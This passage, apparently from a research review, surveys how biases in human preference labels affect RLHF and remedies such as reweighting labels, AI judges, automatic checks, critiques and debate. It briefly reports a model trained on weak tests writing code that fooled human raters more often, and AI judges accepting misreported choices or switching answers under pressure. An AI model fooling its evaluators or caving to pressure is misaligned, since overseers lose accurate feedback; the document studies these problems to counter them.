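These experiments are only indirectly relevant to chatbots. The two ways of judging are nearly the same when raters judge a single answer, so the distinction matters mainly for AI agents that work through many steps. The researchers also did not try to reduce raters' preference for long or confident answers.

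A rater can also apply the right rule to a wrong belief about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns that preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

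To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the researchers showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in random order, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the third.

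The size of this effect is uncertain because 113 of the 259 participants did not pass the quality checks, and the final comparison used 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Still, because the videos were assigned at random, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than an audit would be.

In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues also varied the agent's real ability and the rater's belief about it. The agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and made some of its moves at random. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

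| Agent's random moves | Rater assumes there are none | Rater knows the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about a clumsy agent helped a little, but at 10% clumsiness the rater did better by assuming the agent was perfect. Underestimating a perfect agent did far more damage, lowering its score from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49, depending on how clumsy the rater thought it was. Warnings about an AI's weaknesses could therefore do harm if they are out of date.

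Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and regularly showing them samples of the current model's behaviour. The samples must be representative, because a developer who hid the failures would be manipulating raters.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Once the labels exist, a developer can still change how much the reward model learns from each one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set the rationality coefficient β separately for every comparison. An AI judge first estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

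$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is a threshold and k controls how abruptly β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30.

| Estimated chance of bias, D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 |

A label with a β near zero hardly affects the reward model, so at these settings the formula does little more than keep or discard each label.

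The researchers tested this on questions that people tend to get wrong in known ways. A famous example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The larger of two datasets had about 29,000 such cases covering 29 biases. For each case, the researchers paired a correct option with a biased one and simulated raters who usually picked the biased one. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

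The untrained language model chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. The table shows its results after training.

| Correct labels to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a β of 1, and neither did random values. A fixed β cannot help because it weakens the correct labels as much as the biased ones. The same problem arose on the smaller dataset when the judge assessed only whether the question was tricky. The model then chose correctly 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when the judge assessed the rater's chosen answer. Training with the adjusted β did not noticeably change the model's score on a general test of truthfulness.

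The remedy depends heavily on how well the AI judge recognises each bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing. The remedy also relied on known answers. Horter and colleagues used them to choose k and θ, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores systematically pointed the wrong way and reverse them.

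A judge that can recognise the biased option could label the data on its own. Horter and colleagues did not test that alternative, so the experiment does not show what the simulated human labels added. The method would be more useful where raters know something that the judge doesn't, such as which of two sound explanations is easier to follow. But such preference labels have no answer key, and a longer answer can both appeal to a bias and be better.

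A more ambitious method would learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how simulated people planned their actions. It is impossible to separate what people want from how they err using behaviour alone, so the researchers had to assume either that some of the rewards were known or that people were close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network required approximate planning, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained.

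### AI judges in place of raters

An AI judge does not tire, and a developer can cheaply have it judge every pair in both orders. This is useful because AI judges also have position biases. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, swapped the order of two options from exam questions. GPT-4o kept the same preference in only 67% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The most consistent of the five models did so in 83%.

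Those models are long outdated, but the problem persisted in August 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked leading models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for one position. Models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate after averaging, perhaps because they were less able to tell which proposal was better.

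Wu tested whether AI judges detect when someone misreports their choice, as in the experiment on human raters. Fifteen models each chose between two answers and gave reasons. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models still had access to their first reply and both answers.

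Four models accepted the switch significantly more often when the first reply contained a choice without reasons. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another condition, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but pressed it to change that choice. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of changing was 91.4%.

These figures are more relevant where a judge takes part in a conversation. They do not estimate the error rate of AI labels, because a developer who collects labels normally asks for one judgement and doesn't argue with it. Most of the models were also small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

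The most direct evidence on replacing expert raters with models comes from TASTE, which compares the two. Ten safety researchers scored proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that researcher preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to 50%, and each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

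Part of the models' difficulty came from reading the task too literally. They often focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 69%.

The comparison also favours people, because the answer key is another researcher's opinion, and a model that saw a flaw most researchers miss would lose marks. One commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The results do not show how well either people or models would judge with enough time.

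In *TIGER* (2026), two doctoral researchers and three language models labelled research ideas, and a separate reward model learned from each set of labels. The table shows how often each reward model predicted each researcher's choices.

| Labels used for training | First researcher's choices | Second researcher's choices |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher's | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher's | 75% | 75% |
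| Terra's | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7's | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku's | 54% | 46% |

The other researcher's labels were almost as useful as the researcher's own, but the models' labels were much less useful. Reward models trained on one language model's labels predicted another language model's choices 76% to 91% of the time. AI judges may therefore agree because they share a preference that people do not have. However, only two people provided labels, so the results could reflect the tastes of one research group.

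An AI judge can also give scores close to people's but rank the items differently. If people score three proposals 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 and an AI judge scores them 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, the average error is only 0.13, but the order is reversed. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a milder form of this with scientific proposals. Some AI judges came close to the human panel's average scores, but their rankings matched the panel's less well than individual human reviewers' rankings did. They were most like people when judging clarity and detail, and less like them when judging novelty and feasibility.

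All these studies measure AI judges by their agreement with people. That is sensible when the people are experts who have thought about the question, but an AI judge that agreed perfectly with hurried raters would have the same preference for longer answers. To test whether replacing human raters with an AI judge reduces a bias, researchers need pairs of answers where the better one is known and the bias favours the worse one.

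### Automatic checks

Checking answers automatically, where possible, is the best protection against raters' biases, provided that the check covers what matters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model whose reward depended on only the two easiest tests wrote programs that fooled people more often.

Automatic checks can also help after training. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents had devised training methods that reduced ten failures measured by public benchmarks, including sycophancy and deception. The improvements carried over to a benchmark not used in the work and to models up to 4.7 times as large. A developer might therefore reduce a bias in the finished model without knowing which labels caused it.

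This works only for failures that someone has already identified and learned to measure. Baig and colleagues point out that much AI safety research has no such test, for instance research on the risks of future systems or on whether a model intends to deceive. Tact, humour and fairness are no easier to check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may become less important, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

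### Helping people judge

Developers can also keep human raters and help them, most simply by having them discuss their judgements with another person. In the TASTE project, four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

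| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper credits discussion and confidence filtering together with raising agreement from 53% to 68%. But discussion without filtering did not raise agreement. The gain appeared only among strongly confident judgements, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%. These made up just 65 of the 353 judgements after discussion, so the rise could be due to chance. Filtering also discards more than four fifths of the judgements, probably including most of the difficult ones. The discussions did help by revealing cases where someone had misread a proposal.

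A language model can help by pointing out flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

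In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues found the opposite when a single model argued its case. A likely reason for the difference is that an opponent in a debate can quote the passage that exposes a false argument.

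These tests used tasks with errors to find or a correct answer to identify. A debate about a matter of judgement, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, might only show which debater argues better. Help from an AI can also anchor people's judgements. When people were shown GPT-4's suggested tags, its agreement with the human majority roughly doubled. Rising agreement is therefore poor evidence that assistance works. A fair test has to include cases where the assistant is wrong and count how often people follow it.

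### The charge of paternalism

Reinterpreting labels can look paternalistic, because the system decides that a rater who chose one answer really wanted the other. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of letting a language model overrule explicit feedback, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Shortcuts save people effort, but the researchers see no reason to pass them on to a model whose users may accept its answers with little questioning.

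This reply is convincing for the question about Linda, since most people who understand why the popular answer is impossible would want to change their own answer. It is weaker when the rater's choice could express a value. A rater who prefers a reassuring answer for someone awaiting test results may be avoiding bad news, or may think that kindness matters more than completeness at that moment. An AI judge could call the choice biased in either case. Even a contradiction between someone's choices does not settle whether they are biased, since two of the students in the gambling experiments stood by their contradictory choices after hearing how these could cost them money.

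How serious the charge is depends on which of Coyne's three jobs the raters are doing. It is most serious when they represent the public, because overruling them then defeats the purpose of asking them, at least on questions of value.

Leaving the labels alone is not neutral either, because the developer has already chosen the wording, layout and time allowed, all of which can affect what raters choose. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that companies disclose too little about these decisions for outsiders to assess them.

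A less intrusive method would be to send a suspect label back to the rater with an explanation and keep the second answer, whatever it is. This would require another judgement, and the explanation could sway the rater. To check for that, a developer could also send back some labels that the judge did not suspect, with equally plausible explanations, and count how often raters change those too.
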